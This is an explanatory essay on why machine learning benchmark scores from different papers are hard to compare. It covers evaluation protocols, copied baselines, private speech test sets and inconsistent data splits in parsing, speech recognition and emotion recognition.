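# Why benchmark scores from different papers are hard to compare, and what reporting standards do about it

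## What a benchmark score depends on

Machine learning researchers usually judge a new system by its score on a benchmark, a shared test, and print that score beside scores from earlier papers. Work on speech recognition, translation and language models relies heavily on these comparisons. They are valid only if every group measured its system in the same way. Groups often measure differently, and readers often have no way to check.

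In an invented example, one team publishes a speech recogniser with a word error rate of 6.0%, and a year later another team reports 5.6% for its own recogniser on a dataset of the same name. Lower is better, so the newer system seems to lead by 0.4 points. Anyone choosing between them needs to know what else affected the scores.

### The parts of a test

A dataset is a collection of examples, here recordings with human-written transcripts. Its split is the division of those examples into parts for training, tuning (also called validation) and testing. A metric is the rule that turns a system's outputs on the test part into a number. *Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues) calls a dataset and metric a benchmark only when people treat the pair as an indicator of progress on some wider task, and *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) adds that a research community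 must have adopted it.

Both definitions leave out the evaluation protocol, which is everything that determines a score apart from the system itself: the test items, the split, the preprocessing, the metric's settings and the conditions under which the system runs. Two teams can name the same dataset and metric and still follow different protocols.

Most of the metrics in this field are simple fractions. The numbers in the table are invented.

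| Metric | Calculation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Word error rate (WER) | (substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ words in the reference transcript | (3 + 2 + 1) ÷ 100 = 6.0% |
| Accuracy | correct answers ÷ all test questions | 94 ÷ 100 = 94% |
| Precision | correct items found ÷ all items the system marked | 8 ÷ 10 = 0.80 |
| Recall | correct items found ÷ all items there were to find | 8 ÷ 16 = 0.50 |
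| F1 | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | 2 × 0.80 × 0.50 ÷ 1.30 = 0.62 |

Speech researchers at first counted only the percentage of words a system got right. According to *Challenges and Opportunities in NLP Benchmarking*, they later settled on word error rate (WER) because it directly reflects the work needed to correct the transcript. Precision and recall suit tasks where a system has to find things. For example, if a text contains sixteen personal names and a program marks ten, eight of them correctly, its precision is 80% (eight of ten) and its recall is 50% (eight of sixteen). F1 combines the two into one score that is closer to the lower one, here about 62%.

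Translations and summaries have no single right answer, so the usual metrics count overlap with a text that a person wrote. BLEU counts how many of the short word sequences in a machine translation also occur in a human translation, and ROUGE counts the words or word sequences that a machine summary shares with a human summary. (BLEU is really a family of settings under one name, as Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, showed.)

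### What a gap consists of

Call the older recogniser A and its protocol P, the newer one B and its protocol Q. Write E(A, P) for the error rate that A would show under protocol P if the supply of test recordings never ran out. The reported gap then comes apart like this:

reported gap = [E(A, P) − E(B, P)] + [E(B, P) − E(B, Q)] + sampling error

The first bracket is the system difference, which is what readers want to know. It is the gap between the two recognisers' scores under the same protocol. The second bracket is the protocol difference, the change in B's score between P and Q. Sampling error arises by chance because a test set has a limited number of items, and a different sample would have given slightly different scores.

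Suppose that the test recordings contain 10,000 words, that A makes 600 errors under P, or 6.0%, and that B would also make 600. The system difference is then zero. But the newer team's scoring script treats spelling variants such as "OK" and "okay" as the same word, and 40 of B's errors are of this kind. The script doesn't count them, which leaves 560 errors, so the team reports 5.6%. Leaving chance aside, the sum is 0.4 = 0 + 0.4 + 0. The whole lead comes from the script, though both teams reported their results truthfully. If the older team had used the newer script, A might also have scored 5.6%, or 5.3%, depending on how many spelling variants it produced.

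Differences in protocol can affect scores more than differences between systems do. *Analemma ∞* (2026), a benchmark of models for satellite imagery, compares two rules for splitting the data in a crop-mapping dataset. Switching between them changed the scores of ten models by 7.2 to 23.5 points, while the best two models were 2.8 points apart.

The formula measures the difference between systems under protocol P, which may not be the same under protocol Q. In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024), Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues tested two language models, Llama-2-7B and Falcon-7B, on the same multiple-choice science questions with two common styles of prompt. Llama led by 3.3 points with one style and by 16.9 with the other. Readers with a particular use in mind should therefore ask which protocol comes closest to it.

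Whether training data counts as part of the system depends on the purpose of the comparison. Someone who only wants the better finished recogniser can count its training data as part of the system, but a researcher who claims that a new training method caused the improvement needs to keep the data fixed. Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021) treat this as ordinary experimental logic in *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, since a team that changes the data and the method together cannot tell from the score which of them made the difference.

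Sampling error can be larger than the 0.4 points at issue. A system that answers 94% of 1,000 independent questions correctly has a standard error of √(0.94 × 0.06 ÷ 1,000), or about 0.75 percentage points. Words in a transcript are not independent, so the formula does not apply directly to WER, but sampling error can still exceed a small difference in WER. Language models add another source of variation because the same model can answer the same question differently on another run. Biderman and colleagues distinguish this from the variation due to which questions are in the test, and a careful report would measure both.

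### Running both systems, or copying a score

In a controlled comparison, one team runs both systems under one protocol. P and Q are then the same, so the protocol difference is zero and only the system difference and chance remain. *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) singles out the example of Mistral 7B, a language model whose developers reran every comparison model through their own evaluation pipeline.

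When a paper copies a score from an earlier publication, the protocol difference is unknown. It may well be zero, but readers cannot tell, so they cannot say how much of a gap in scores comes from the systems. *Rollout Cards* (2026) describes the same problem for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks over many steps. It notes that published scores alone do not show whether a gap to earlier work reflects the agents' behaviour or merely the rule for reporting it. Copying also makes sampling error harder to deal with, because a significance test needs both systems' outputs and, as Marie and colleagues point out, authors who copy a score do not have the older system's outputs.

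Rerunning systems under the same protocol removes the protocol difference, but a rerun system may perform worse than the version its developers tested. Liao and colleagues cite a study of three public implementations of one reinforcement-learning algorithm. On the same simulated running task, the best earned an average reward of nearly 2,000, against 500 for another. Authors also tend to tune their own method more carefully than its rivals. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) lists two problems in research on satellite imagery: authors may copy numbers without noting that the source used a different split, and they may rerun a rival with a less thorough search for good settings than its developers made.

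### Why authors copy anyway

Copying scores is risky, but researchers mostly do it for practical reasons. To rerun a rival system, a team has to obtain it, get it working and sometimes train it again. Marie and colleagues name the time and money saved as the advantage of copying. Even rescoring old outputs takes work. In image segmentation, where programs mark out a target in a picture, *From Formulas to Protocols* (2026) describes researchers who have to collect other groups' prediction maps and rescore them all because the original papers left out details of the protocol. Running a full set of benchmarks on a language model behind a paid interface costs money every time. Biderman and colleagues observe that this expense falls hardest on independent researchers, whose results would be the most credible.

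Researchers sometimes can't rerun a benchmark on another model because they don't have access to it. When Meta introduced the first Llama models in 2023, Google's PaLM and DeepMind's Chinchilla weren't publicly available. To compare Llama with them, Meta's researchers had to use the scores in the two models' technical reports.

Reviewers also put some pressure on researchers to compare their scores with earlier ones. Researchers usually show that a method has merit by beating prior work on a known test, so a paper without a table of earlier results looks unfinished. Comparing with older results also keeps researchers using older metrics. Marie and colleagues found a reviewer of a 2017 conference submission who was "rather suspicious" because it reported only METEOR, a different translation metric, and not BLEU. Marie and colleagues suspect that many researchers keep using BLEU to make their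 scores somewhat comparable with those in earlier papers, though they consider this comparability largely illusory.

Language-model reports still commonly take comparison scores from other reports. In Türkoğlu's sample, 22 of 40 did so for at least some of their scores.

### Comparable is not the same as reproducible

People often discuss these problems as reproducibility, which blurs the differences between repeating, independently reproducing and comparing results. Repeating a result means running the original code on the original data and getting the same number. Reproducing it independently means rebuilding the system from its published description and getting roughly the same number. Comparing two results requires a common protocol. A reader could repeat both the 6.0% and the 5.6% exactly and still not know which recogniser is better, because the two numbers were measured under different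 protocols.

English parsing is the reverse case. Researchers could compare scores for decades, even though they struggled to rebuild one of the best-known systems. A parser divides a sentence into nested phrases. Around 1990, parser builders could hardly compare their systems, because their grammars divided the same sentence into different phrases. *A Procedure for Quantitatively Comparing the Syntactic Coverage of English Grammars* (Black, Abney and colleagues, 1991) begins with a small demonstration in which each grammarian wrote down the ideal analysis of the same three sentences. In one, about a retired baseball player, the only phrases that all of them recognised were "a batting coach" and "as a batting coach".

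To remedy this, they discarded the points of disagreement before scoring. The procedure deletes auxiliary verbs, "not", the "to" of infinitives, possessive endings, punctuation and empty elements. It then removes any brackets that enclose a single word or nothing, and compares the remaining brackets with those of a handmade parse. The grammarians' ideal parses of 14 trial sentences had an average recall of 94% when scored against the majority analysis.

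One of their worked examples is the phrase "the prospect of cutting back spending". The hand-made parse groups "the prospect" together, while the candidate parse groups "prospect of cutting back spending" and adds a bracket around "cutting back". The hand-made parse has four phrases, the candidate has five, and they share three, so recall is 3/4 and precision is 3/5. Later parsing papers report F1, which would be 0.67 here.

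This measure became known as PARSEVAL. Its written definition left some details open, such as whether to count punctuation or the node at the top of the tree. Post credits a shared scoring program, evalb, with settling such questions, because it came with a settings file that specified each choice. Evalb did not follow the 1991 text exactly. Black and colleagues ignored phrase labels, whereas evalb counts a phrase as correct only if its label also matches, according to *A Novel Alignment-based Approach for PARSEVAL Measures* (Jo, Park and Park, 2024). This difference hardly mattered for comparison between papers, since everyone ran the same program.

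Parsing researchers also used the same data in the same way. They mostly used the Wall Street Journal portion of the Penn Treebank, a large collection of English text with hand-made parses. UFAL's *Penn Treebank*, a wiki page from a linguistics institute in Prague, gives the customary split: sections 02–21 for training, 00, 01, 22 and 24 for development and tuning, and 23 for the final test. With the test items, split and scorer all fixed, parsing scores have, in Post's words, been "safely compared across papers for decades". The arrangement remained in use through several generations of parsers, and AllenNLP's *evalb_bracketing_scorer*, part of a toolkit for neural language processing, still calls evalb with the old settings file by default.

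Researchers got comparable parsing scores partly by agreeing to test a simpler task than the real one. The scoring program can score a parser only if the parser's words and sentence boundaries match the treebank's exactly. Jo and colleagues object that this excludes systems that start from raw text and split it themselves, which is how parsers run in practice.

Comparable scores also did not make the parsers easy to reproduce. Michael Collins, who co-wrote evalb, built an influential parser in the late 1990s and documented it in his thesis. Bikel (2003), in *Intricacies of Collins' Parsing Model*, rebuilt it from the published details and got 11% more errors, in relative terms, than Collins had reported. The gap came from many small unpublished choices, many of them in how the program prepared its training trees, and Bikel recovered them only with Collins's help and a look at his code. Another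 researcher's version of an earlier Collins model had come out about 16.7% worse. Researchers who rebuilt Collins's parser from the thesis, instead of copying his score, would therefore have compared their work with a weaker parser than the original. Because everybody in this field already shared a protocol, the copied score was the fairer baseline.

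## Test data that other researchers cannot obtain

Parsing researchers could compare scores across papers partly because they all had section 23 of the Penn Treebank. Speech recognition has shared test sets too, but companies also test their recognisers on their own recordings and publish those error rates in technical reports. Nobody outside the company can then run a second system under the same protocol. If another paper copies one of these error rates for comparison, its readers can't find out how much of the gap between systems comes from the protocol, as a determined reader could with a public test set by rerunning one of the systems.

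### Who can get the data, and why others can't

Anyone can download LibriSpeech, a widely used set of English audiobook recordings. Other datasets come under a licence that lets a researcher use the data but not pass them on, sometimes for a fee. *Earnings-21* (2021), which introduced a free test set from the transcription company Rev, notes that many traditional speech test sets are not free, and that this limits who can use them. Some owners hand out data on request. The makers of *SpokesBiz* (2023), a collection of conversational Polish, give it to anyone who fills in a form, for non-commercial use. An in-house test set never leaves the company that made it. Lastly, an organiser can hold the test data and score everyone's systems on them. (*Charting the European LLM Benchmarking Landscape* (2025), which classifies tests for language models, also has a category for tests whose questions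 are public but whose answers are not.)

In-house test sets rule out a comparison because other teams cannot run their systems on them. A fee or a form may delay a second team, but the team can still run its system on the same recordings or have an organiser run it for them.

Owners keep test data back for several reasons. One is privacy, since a recorded phone call contains a customer's voice and often a name, an address or a booking. *WER we are and WER we think we are* (Szymański, Żelasko and colleagues, 2020) tested three commercial recognisers on real call-centre conversations for the communications company Avaya, but legal constraints prevented it from releasing the calls or giving details of the recognisers. Another reason is copyright. LibriSpeech avoids this problem by using public-domain audiobooks, but a company that transcribes other people's online videos would generally need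 permission to distribute them. Good transcripts are also expensive, and a rival could use them to improve its own product. Some owners also want to keep test items out of training data, because a model that has already seen the test can score well without being better at the task.

An owner who worries only that competitors will train on the recordings could give them to an outside organiser and let competitors submit their systems for testing, but an owner bound by customers' privacy may not be able to share the recordings even with the organiser.

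### What outsiders can no longer do

If a company reports a word error rate of 7% on its own recordings, another team can't test its new recogniser on them, or an older one whose behaviour it knows well. Such reruns sometimes reveal large discrepancies. Alibaba's *Fun-ASR Technical Report* (2025) lists an error rate of 2.84% for ByteDance's recogniser Seed-ASR on the harder part of LibriSpeech. When Alibaba's team ran the commercial Seed-ASR service on the same recordings, they got 5.69%, twice as much. The service may run a different version of the model, or Alibaba's team may have set it up differently. They could find the discrepancy only because LibriSpeech is public.

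Outsiders can't check the transcripts of a private set either. Users of WenetSpeech, a public collection of Mandarin speech, discussed on the project's website mismatches between its recordings and transcripts, and Alibaba's *Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR Technical Report* (2026) then scored its tests against corrected transcripts. If an in-house set has the same fault, only its owner can find it. A less obvious fault arises when a recogniser wrote the first version of the transcripts. If that recogniser is later scored against them, it can look accurate merely because its output matches its own earlier text. *Assessing the Reusability of Public Speech Resources for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) criticises a Central Kurdish speech project for using the same recogniser to write the text and later to score the speech.

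The difficulty of a test set is even harder to judge from a description. *ContextASR-Bench* (2025) reports that Kimi-Audio had an error rate of 0.76% on one public set of Mandarin read aloud and 29.3% on meetings recorded with a distant microphone. The Central Kurdish recogniser had an error rate of 8% on one benchmark and 20% on another. Error rates also vary by accent within call-centre English. *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues* (2026) covers fourteen accents, and for several models the error rates on the easiest and hardest accents differed by more than 10 points. A company could therefore move its WER by several points, without intending to mislead, by including more or fewer Scottish or Singaporean callers. Without knowing how difficult the recordings were, a reader can't tell whether the 7% is excellent or poor.

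An in-house test can also favour the company's own recogniser because the test recordings may well come from the same product as the training recordings, with the same microphones, customers and topics. *ASR in German* (2022) reviews earlier work which found that recognisers trained on one dataset do much better on that dataset's test split than on other datasets. Tencent's *Hy ASR 3.0 Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes a last stage of training on hard cases from real-world usage, and an in-house test on "real-world business data". Tencent removes near-duplicates of test recordings from its training data, which is sensible, but outsiders can't check how well this worked, and it doesn't remove the advantage of training on the same kind of speech.

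Readers also lose the possibility of a paired test, which compares two systems recording by recording.

### Why the larger improvement may come from the weaker method

Comparing improvements instead of scores may not avoid these problems. In an invented example, paper A adds a new training method to a standard recogniser and cuts its WER from 20% to 16% on a private test set. Paper B adds a different method to the same recogniser and cuts its WER from 8% to 6.8% on another private set. Method A has the larger absolute gain (4 points against 1.2) and the larger relative gain (4 ÷ 20 = 20% against 1.2 ÷ 8 = 15%). It seems better on both measures, but the gains were measured on different test sets.

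Whether one method is better than the other depends on which errors each removes. If each test set contains 10,000 words, the standard recogniser makes 2,000 errors on A's set and 800 on B's.

If method A removes 20% of every kind of error and method B removes 15%, method A would lower the error rate on B's set to 6.4% and do better than method B on both sets.

Now suppose both methods fix only the errors that background noise causes. Noise causes 1,200 of the 2,000 errors on A's recordings and 300 of the 800 on B's, which are quieter. Method A removed 400 errors, a third of the noise errors in its set, and method B removed 120, or 40% of those in its set. If the teams swapped test sets and these rates held, method B would remove 480 errors from A's set and method A would remove 100 from B's, so method B would do better on both sets.

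| System | WER on A's set | WER on B's set |
|---|---|---|
| Standard recogniser | 20.0% | 8.0% |
| Method A, if the methods fix all kinds of error equally | **16.0%** | 6.4% |
| Method B, if the methods fix all kinds of error equally | 17.0% | **6.8%** |
| Method A, if the methods fix only noise errors | **16.0%** | 7.0% |
| Method B, if the methods fix only noise errors | 15.2% | **6.8%** |

The papers published only the first row and the bold figures, which are the same under both assumptions, so a reader can't tell which method is better. In practice, the two papers would probably also start from different recognisers, and a weaker recogniser usually leaves more easy errors to remove.

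Real relative gains vary just as much with the recordings. Alibaba's team trained Fun-ASR on speech with added noise and tested the effect on recordings from eleven kinds of places (*Fun-ASR Technical Report*). The error rate fell from 14.27% to 8.81% in supermarkets, a relative cut of 38%, but only from 13.89% to 13.87% on the recordings labelled "walkstreet", a relative cut of 0.1%. The starting error rates were almost the same, so they don't predict the size of the gain. The average over all eleven was 13%, but if the team had only had supermarket recordings, it could have truthfully reported 38%.

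### In-house results in recent speech reports

The Fun-ASR developers report results on public datasets and on what they call industry datasets in separate tables. For the industry datasets, they collected videos posted on YouTube and the Chinese site Bilibili after 30 June 2025 and had people transcribe them. Their evaluation section names conditions such as "Home Scenario" and "Complex Background" but doesn't give the hours of audio, the number of speakers or their accents. Kimi-Audio beat Fun-ASR on four of the eight public tests, but its average error rate on the industry data was 13.54%, compared with 7.60% for Fun-ASR. The developers conclude that public tests may not reflect real-world performance. That may be right, but the figures would look the same if the industry recordings happened to resemble Fun-ASR's training data, and an outsider can't tell which explanation is correct.

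Later reports follow the same pattern. Alibaba's *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* (2026) lists the types of speech in its in-house suite: 16 groups of English accents, 22 Chinese dialects, heavy noise, tongue-twisters, and elderly people and children. The larger of the two Qwen3-ASR models came first on all seven parts, while rivals won several of the public tests. Tencent's *Hy ASR 3.0 Technical Report* gives no hours or accents for its four main in-house sets, which cover Mandarin, English, Cantonese and speech that switches between languages. Tencent's system came first on all four. *Spark-Audio 1.0 Technical Report* (2026) gives the number of dialects in its in-house recordings but otherwise describes them only as coming from real-world application scenarios. Its model had the lowest error rate on every in-house recognition test and mixed results on public ones.

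The gap between public and in-house results is widest for Chinese dialects. The table gives character error rates, which work like WER but count characters instead of words. In each pair, the developer's own system comes first. *Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR Technical Report* (2026) supplies one of the rows. It covers the version Alibaba introduced in October 2026, a month after Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR, the successor to Fun-ASR.

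| Report | Rival | Public sets | In-house set |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Spark-Audio 1.0 Technical Report*, dialects | best of those tested | 4.71% against 3.46% | 14.29% against 19.79% |
| *Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR Technical Report*, dialects | Tencent's preview model | 4.55% against 4.61% | 10.38% against 17.13% |
| *Hy ASR 3.0 Technical Report*, Cantonese | Alibaba's FunASR Flash | 5.06% against 5.74% | 4.81% against 19.40% |

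The differences between public and in-house results may have innocent explanations. The public set in the Spark-Audio row covers standard Mandarin and eight varieties close to it, while the in-house set covers 202 dialects, so a system could easily trail on one and lead on the other. The Cantonese result is harder to explain, because FunASR Flash makes about 13% more errors than Tencent's model on the public sets but four times as many on Tencent's own. Perhaps FunASR Flash turned some of the Cantonese into standard written Chinese, which a transcription test would count as wrong, or perhaps Tencent's recordings are very different from those in the public sets. Other researchers could quickly find out if the recordings were available.

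Rankings on private test data can be unstable. On Alibaba's own dialect suite, two competing speech recognisers changed places between September and October. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR Technical Report*, published in September, gave an average error rate over 16 dialects of 16.77% for ByteDance's Doubao and 20.40% for Tencent's preview model. *Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR Technical Report*, published in October, gave 20.23% for Doubao and 17.13% for Tencent, also over 16 dialects. In September the systems had to translate nine of the dialects into Mandarin and transcribe the other seven as spoken, whereas in October they had to transcribe all 16. This change probably accounts for much of the reversal, but the recordings or the commercial services could also have changed. Readers need the task description to interpret either set of figures.

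Language-model developers keep test data private too. OpenAI has a private split of GDPval, its test of professional work tasks, and outsiders can't run a rival model on it. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation in several languages, keeps all its scored items private but runs many models on them and publishes the results on a leaderboard. Readers can compare scores within that leaderboard, but not with scores that another team measured on other sentences.

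### The case for private test sets

A private test set does not undermine comparisons within a single paper. Tencent ran all the rival systems itself, so its tables are controlled comparisons. The problem arises when someone compares a score from those tables with one from elsewhere.

Private recordings can also be much closer to what a product has to handle. Szymański and colleagues point out that the standard public sets of telephone speech are more than 20 years old, that their speakers discussed topics from a list, and that such benchmarks include very few non-native speakers. A bank choosing a recogniser for its call centre learns more from real calls about finance, even another company's, than from audiobooks. *Speech LLMs are Contextual Reasoning Transcribers* (2026) gives in-house English sets more weight than public ones, on the grounds that they better reflect what users experience.

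The other argument concerns contamination, the presence of test items in a model's training data. Developers train speech recognisers on tens of millions of hours of audio and often don't disclose its source. *PazaBench* (2026), a speech benchmark for African languages, warns that public test sets may overlap with that training data. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025) acknowledges that it cannot fully rule out contamination. It tests on several datasets so that a suspiciously good result on one stands out, and it includes datasets whose licences forbid commercial use, which should discourage companies from training on them.

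Keeping the test set private helps less than one might expect. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, distinguish five ways in which information about the answers can reach a model:

- The test items themselves are in the training data.
- The items are private, but the documents from which someone wrote them are in the training data.
- The model learned during training how an event turned out that the test asks it to predict.
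- The items are new, but they follow a pattern so common in training that the model can skip the intended reasoning.
- The model finds the answers during the test, for instance by searching the web.

By their account, keeping the test set private closes only the first of these routes. Most of the list concerns question answering more than transcription, but the second route applies directly to speech. A company can keep its transcripts of a talk secret while the talk and its subtitles are online for anyone to train on. The Fun-ASR developers therefore used only videos newer than their training data. This works for Fun-ASR, but not for recognisers that other companies train later, which may well have learned from the same videos. The set therefore becomes less trustworthy for comparisons every month.

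*Benchmarking is Broken* raises a different objection, that a private benchmark gives its curator sole control of access, updates and scoring. Readers can't tell whether a reported gain comes from a better system or from a favourable choice of items. Either could explain the in-house results above. A developer that tunes its product on realistic speech should do well on it, but a developer with dozens of internal test sets also chooses which ones to report.

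Private results are therefore good evidence that one system made fewer errors than another on this company's recordings, as the company scored them. They provide almost no evidence for ranking systems from different papers.

### What partial release can repair

The most common remedy is to run the same systems in the same way on a public test set too. Szymański and colleagues show why this is useful. They describe their private set in unusual detail. It contains 50 calls from five business areas, and 2.2 of its 8.5 hours of audio are speech. Two professionals transcribed it. The three speech recognisers they tested had error rates of 16.5% to 19.2% on this set. At the time, the best published error rates on two public sets of telephone speech, Switchboard and CallHome, were 5% and 9%. A reader with only these numbers would conclude that real calls are far harder than the benchmarks.

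But the team also ran the three recognisers on the public sets, and got 10.2% to 11.6% on Switchboard and 15.9% to 18.6% on CallHome. Each recogniser was only 0.2 to 0.7 points worse on the real calls than on CallHome, so the gap from the published 9% had little to do with the calls. The team suggests two causes for the gap. They fed the recognisers five-minute stretches of audio, whereas researchers usually cut the recordings into separate utterances first, and research systems usually have a language model fitted to the test in question. The public results also let readers check the paper's claim that real conversations are harder than traditional test sets, and they weaken it, at least for CallHome.

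Readers can't use an anchor to calculate the gap on private data, though. In Tencent's results, nobody could have predicted the fourfold gap on private Cantonese from the 13% gap on public Cantonese. The anchor also has to be newly measured, not copied from an earlier paper. Both Qwen-Audio reports put copied scores and the team's own runs in separate panels and advise readers to compare mainly among the team's own runs.

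Owners can also publish more about a private test set without releasing the set itself. For example, a company could list the word count of every utterance and the number of errors each system made on it. Nobody could reconstruct a customer's call from these counts, but outsiders could run a paired test between the listed systems and see whether a few very bad recordings account for the whole gap. They still couldn't add a system of their own or check the transcripts. *M-GATE* releases ten to twenty sample grammar items per language that were never part of the live test, so that readers can judge the form and difficulty. If contamination is the only worry, delaying the release may be enough. *CleanScore* (2026), a method for auditing language-model benchmarks, kept its test items private until scoring was finished and then released them with the models' outputs. Anybody can now check the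 original results, but a model trained after the release may have seen the items.

*Excess Separability* (2026) proposes making contamination easier to detect by setting aside a random part of every new benchmark and releasing it separately, or only to people who agree not to pass it on. Because the split is random, the two parts should be equally hard, and a model that does clearly better on one has probably seen it. Releasing a random part of a private test set would also help with comparisons between papers. A random tenth of a company's calls would be a much better anchor than a set of audiobooks, if those callers agreed to the release.

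When a company can't share real recordings, it could release a synthetic version made by having a speech generator read the transcripts aloud. *ContextASR-Bench* already uses synthetic speech. Anyone can test a system on such data, but the results may not reflect performance on real conversation. Szymański and colleagues object that generated speech lacks much of the intonation and many of the non-verbal sounds of real conversation. Redaction has a similar drawback. In the calls they studied, error rates were highest for bookings and telecommunications, which they attribute to the many dates, places, sums of money and product names. A privacy officer would want to cut many of the same words, which would make the redacted set easier than the original.

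Some teams look for realistic speech that they can publish. Rev needed test data from many speakers and technical fields, so for *Earnings-21* it used earnings calls, in which companies discuss their results with investors. *REMORA* (2026), which describes a voice assistant that helps people remember conversations, uses public test sets, including LibriSpeech, instead of new recordings so that others can reproduce its figures. It mixes noise from another public collection into part of the speech at three fixed levels. Added noise only crudely imitates a real kitchen or street, but another team can build the same test and run its own recogniser on it.

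## One dataset divided, filtered or labelled in different ways

Teams that use the same published recordings still have to decide which to train on, which to test on and which to leave out. If the makers of the dataset have not fixed these choices, each team makes its own, and papers report scores from different tests under the same name. Research on recognising emotion in speech has produced some of the best measurements of how much this matters.

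### Ten actors and no official test set

IEMOCAP, released in 2008, is probably the best-known dataset of emotional speech. Ten actors recorded about twelve hours of English conversation in five sessions, each with one man and one woman. They performed some scenes from scripts and improvised others. Annotators gave each turn an emotion label such as "angry", "frustrated" or "excited". The makers never defined an official test set.

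Antoniou, Katsamanis and colleagues (2023), in *Designing and Evaluating Speech Emotion Recognition Systems*, collected the results of 18 papers on IEMOCAP. The papers differed in four main ways:

- Nine of them reported results from random splits, in which the same actors speak in the training and test data. The rest used only speaker-independent tests, which keep the test speakers out of training.
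- Most used cross-validation, which means dividing the data into parts called folds, testing on each fold in turn after training on the others, and combining the results. Speaker-independent tests had either five folds, one for each session, or ten, one for each actor. Two papers tested on Session 5 alone.
- Some tested only on the improvised scenes.
- Many merged "excited" with "happy", but some dropped the recordings labelled "happy" and used "excited" in their place.

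The papers also use two kinds of accuracy. Weighted accuracy is ordinary accuracy, while unweighted accuracy is the average recall across emotions, so rare emotions count as much as common ones. In the most popular version of the data, 1,708 of 5,531 recordings are neutral. A system that labelled every recording neutral would have a weighted accuracy of 31% and an unweighted accuracy of 25%.

The table gives weighted accuracies from the papers that Antoniou and colleagues collected. HuBERT is a model that learns general features of speech from unlabelled recordings, and GLAM is a smaller network trained only on the emotion data.

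| System | One protocol | Another protocol | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT system, first group | shared speakers, 5 folds: 79.58% | new speakers, 10 folds: 73.01% | −6.6 |
| HuBERT system, second group | shared speakers, 5 folds: 81.0% | new speakers, 5 folds: 74.2% | −6.8 |
| System with co-attention | new speakers, 5 folds: 69.80% | new speakers, 10 folds: 71.64% | +1.8 |
| GLAM | all scenes: 73.70% | improvised scenes only: 81.18% | +7.5 |

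The first group changed the number of folds as well as the speakers, which probably hides a little of the effect, because ten folds leave more data for training and tend to raise the score slightly. The second group changed only the speakers and saw almost the same drop. Two more systems in the collection lost 6.5 and 6.9 points when their developers tested them on new speakers and also went from five folds to ten. A system trained on recordings of an actor both angry and calm can learn how that person's voice changes, but this doesn't help it classify a new speaker.

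GLAM's developers used random folds and left out "happy". Antoniou and colleagues retrained GLAM in the same way and got nearly the published 73.70%. It scored 63.82% under the common protocol they applied to every system they could run. They present the drop as evidence of the effect leaving out "happy" can have, but the common protocol also tests on new speakers and uses ten folds. Results from the other systems suggest that testing on new speakers could alone account for most of the 9.9-point drop.

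This drop puts GLAM behind Light-SERNet, another small network. The Light-SERNet paper had reported 70.23% on ten folds that tested on new speakers, 3.5 points below GLAM's published score. Under the common protocol, Light-SERNet scored 71.43%, 7.6 points above GLAM.

Antoniou and colleagues tried to rerun nine systems with public code and marked five as reproducible. *EMO-SUPERB* (Wu, Chou and colleagues, 2024) cites them for the claim that 80.77% of papers on speech emotion have results that nobody can reproduce. Antoniou and colleagues do not give this percentage. It seems to come from their tables of published results, which have 26 rows. Subtracting the five reproducible systems leaves 21, which is 80.77% of 26. But several rows belong to the same paper, and nobody tried to rerun many of the others.

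### Familiar voices and familiar words

Training and test data can share dialogue as well as speakers. Different pairs of actors in IEMOCAP performed the same scripts, so a system can be tested on almost the same dialogue it was trained on.

Pepino, Riera and colleagues (2020), in *Fusion Approaches for Emotion Recognition from Speech Using Acoustic and Text-Based Features*, compared three ways of dividing a dataset into five folds. The first assigned recordings at random. The second used one session per fold, which keeps the test speakers out of training. The third also separated the scripts, testing on one and training on the others. The researchers ran one system that used only the sound and another that used only human-made transcripts.

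The sound system scored higher on random folds than on session folds or folds with separate scripts, which gave similar results. The text system's scores were too high on both random and session folds, because it had seen much of the test dialogue in training. With separate scripts, the two systems were about level, with an average recall of 56.0% for sound and 55.2% for text, whereas earlier papers had put text well ahead. The folds also affected which size of text model seemed best, so a team that tunes on the easier folds could pick the wrong model.

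Systems that use only sound can also learn the sentences. Atmaja and Sasou (2022), in *Effect of different splitting criteria on the performance of speech emotion recognition*, used a Japanese dataset in which 100 people each read the same 200 sentences. Fifty sentences belong to each of four emotions, so a system that recognises the sentence knows the answer. With equal amounts of training data, the accuracy of their sound-only system was:

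| Test recordings | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| random selection | 89.40% |
| new speakers, familiar sentences | 86.64% |
| new speakers, new sentences | 70.65% |
| familiar speakers, new sentences | 62.35% |

Familiar sentences helped this system far more than familiar speakers did. Oddly, new sentences were harder when the speakers were familiar than when they were new. Each test had 400 recordings, so if all 100 speakers took part in the harder test, it contained only four different sentences, and one or two difficult ones could explain the result.

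In *Beyond Accuracy*, Baah-Mensah and Owusu (2026) found that sharing speakers between training and test data raises some systems' scores more than others, so it can change the rankings. They tested seven systems from five papers on three small datasets of acted emotion (IEMOCAP was not among them), with shared speakers and with new ones. Accuracy was lower with new speakers in all 21 combinations of system and dataset, by between 6.9 and 63.1 points. On RAVDESS, which has 24 speakers, EmoFormer scored 91.5% with shared speakers and a system built on the speech model wav2vec 2.0 scored 84.7%. With new speakers, EmoFormer fell to 55.2% and the wav2vec 2.0 system to 70.8%.

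Part of EmoFormer's fall may instead be due to altered copies of the recordings. Its original developers added stretched and pitch-shifted copies before they split the data, so a test recording could have a near-copy in the training set. Baah-Mensah and Owusu did the same in the shared-speaker test but not in the other. The wav2vec system used no such copies.

### A recommended protocol, and who follows it

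Antoniou and colleagues ask researchers to report one common result on IEMOCAP before adding any variants they like. The common result uses four classes: neutral, sad, angry, and a merged class of happy and excited. This leaves 5,531 recordings, which researchers split into ten folds, each with one actor for testing, one for validation and eight for training. Antoniou and colleagues consider five folds, split by session, just as reasonable.

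With ten folds, one per actor, however, the test speaker's voice can still end up in the training data. The actors recorded in pairs, and Wu and colleagues point out that a recording cut out for one speaker often contains some of the partner's speech. They therefore keep both actors of a session on the same side of the split. Both arrangements still allow the same scripts in the training and test data, which makes them too easy for systems that use text.

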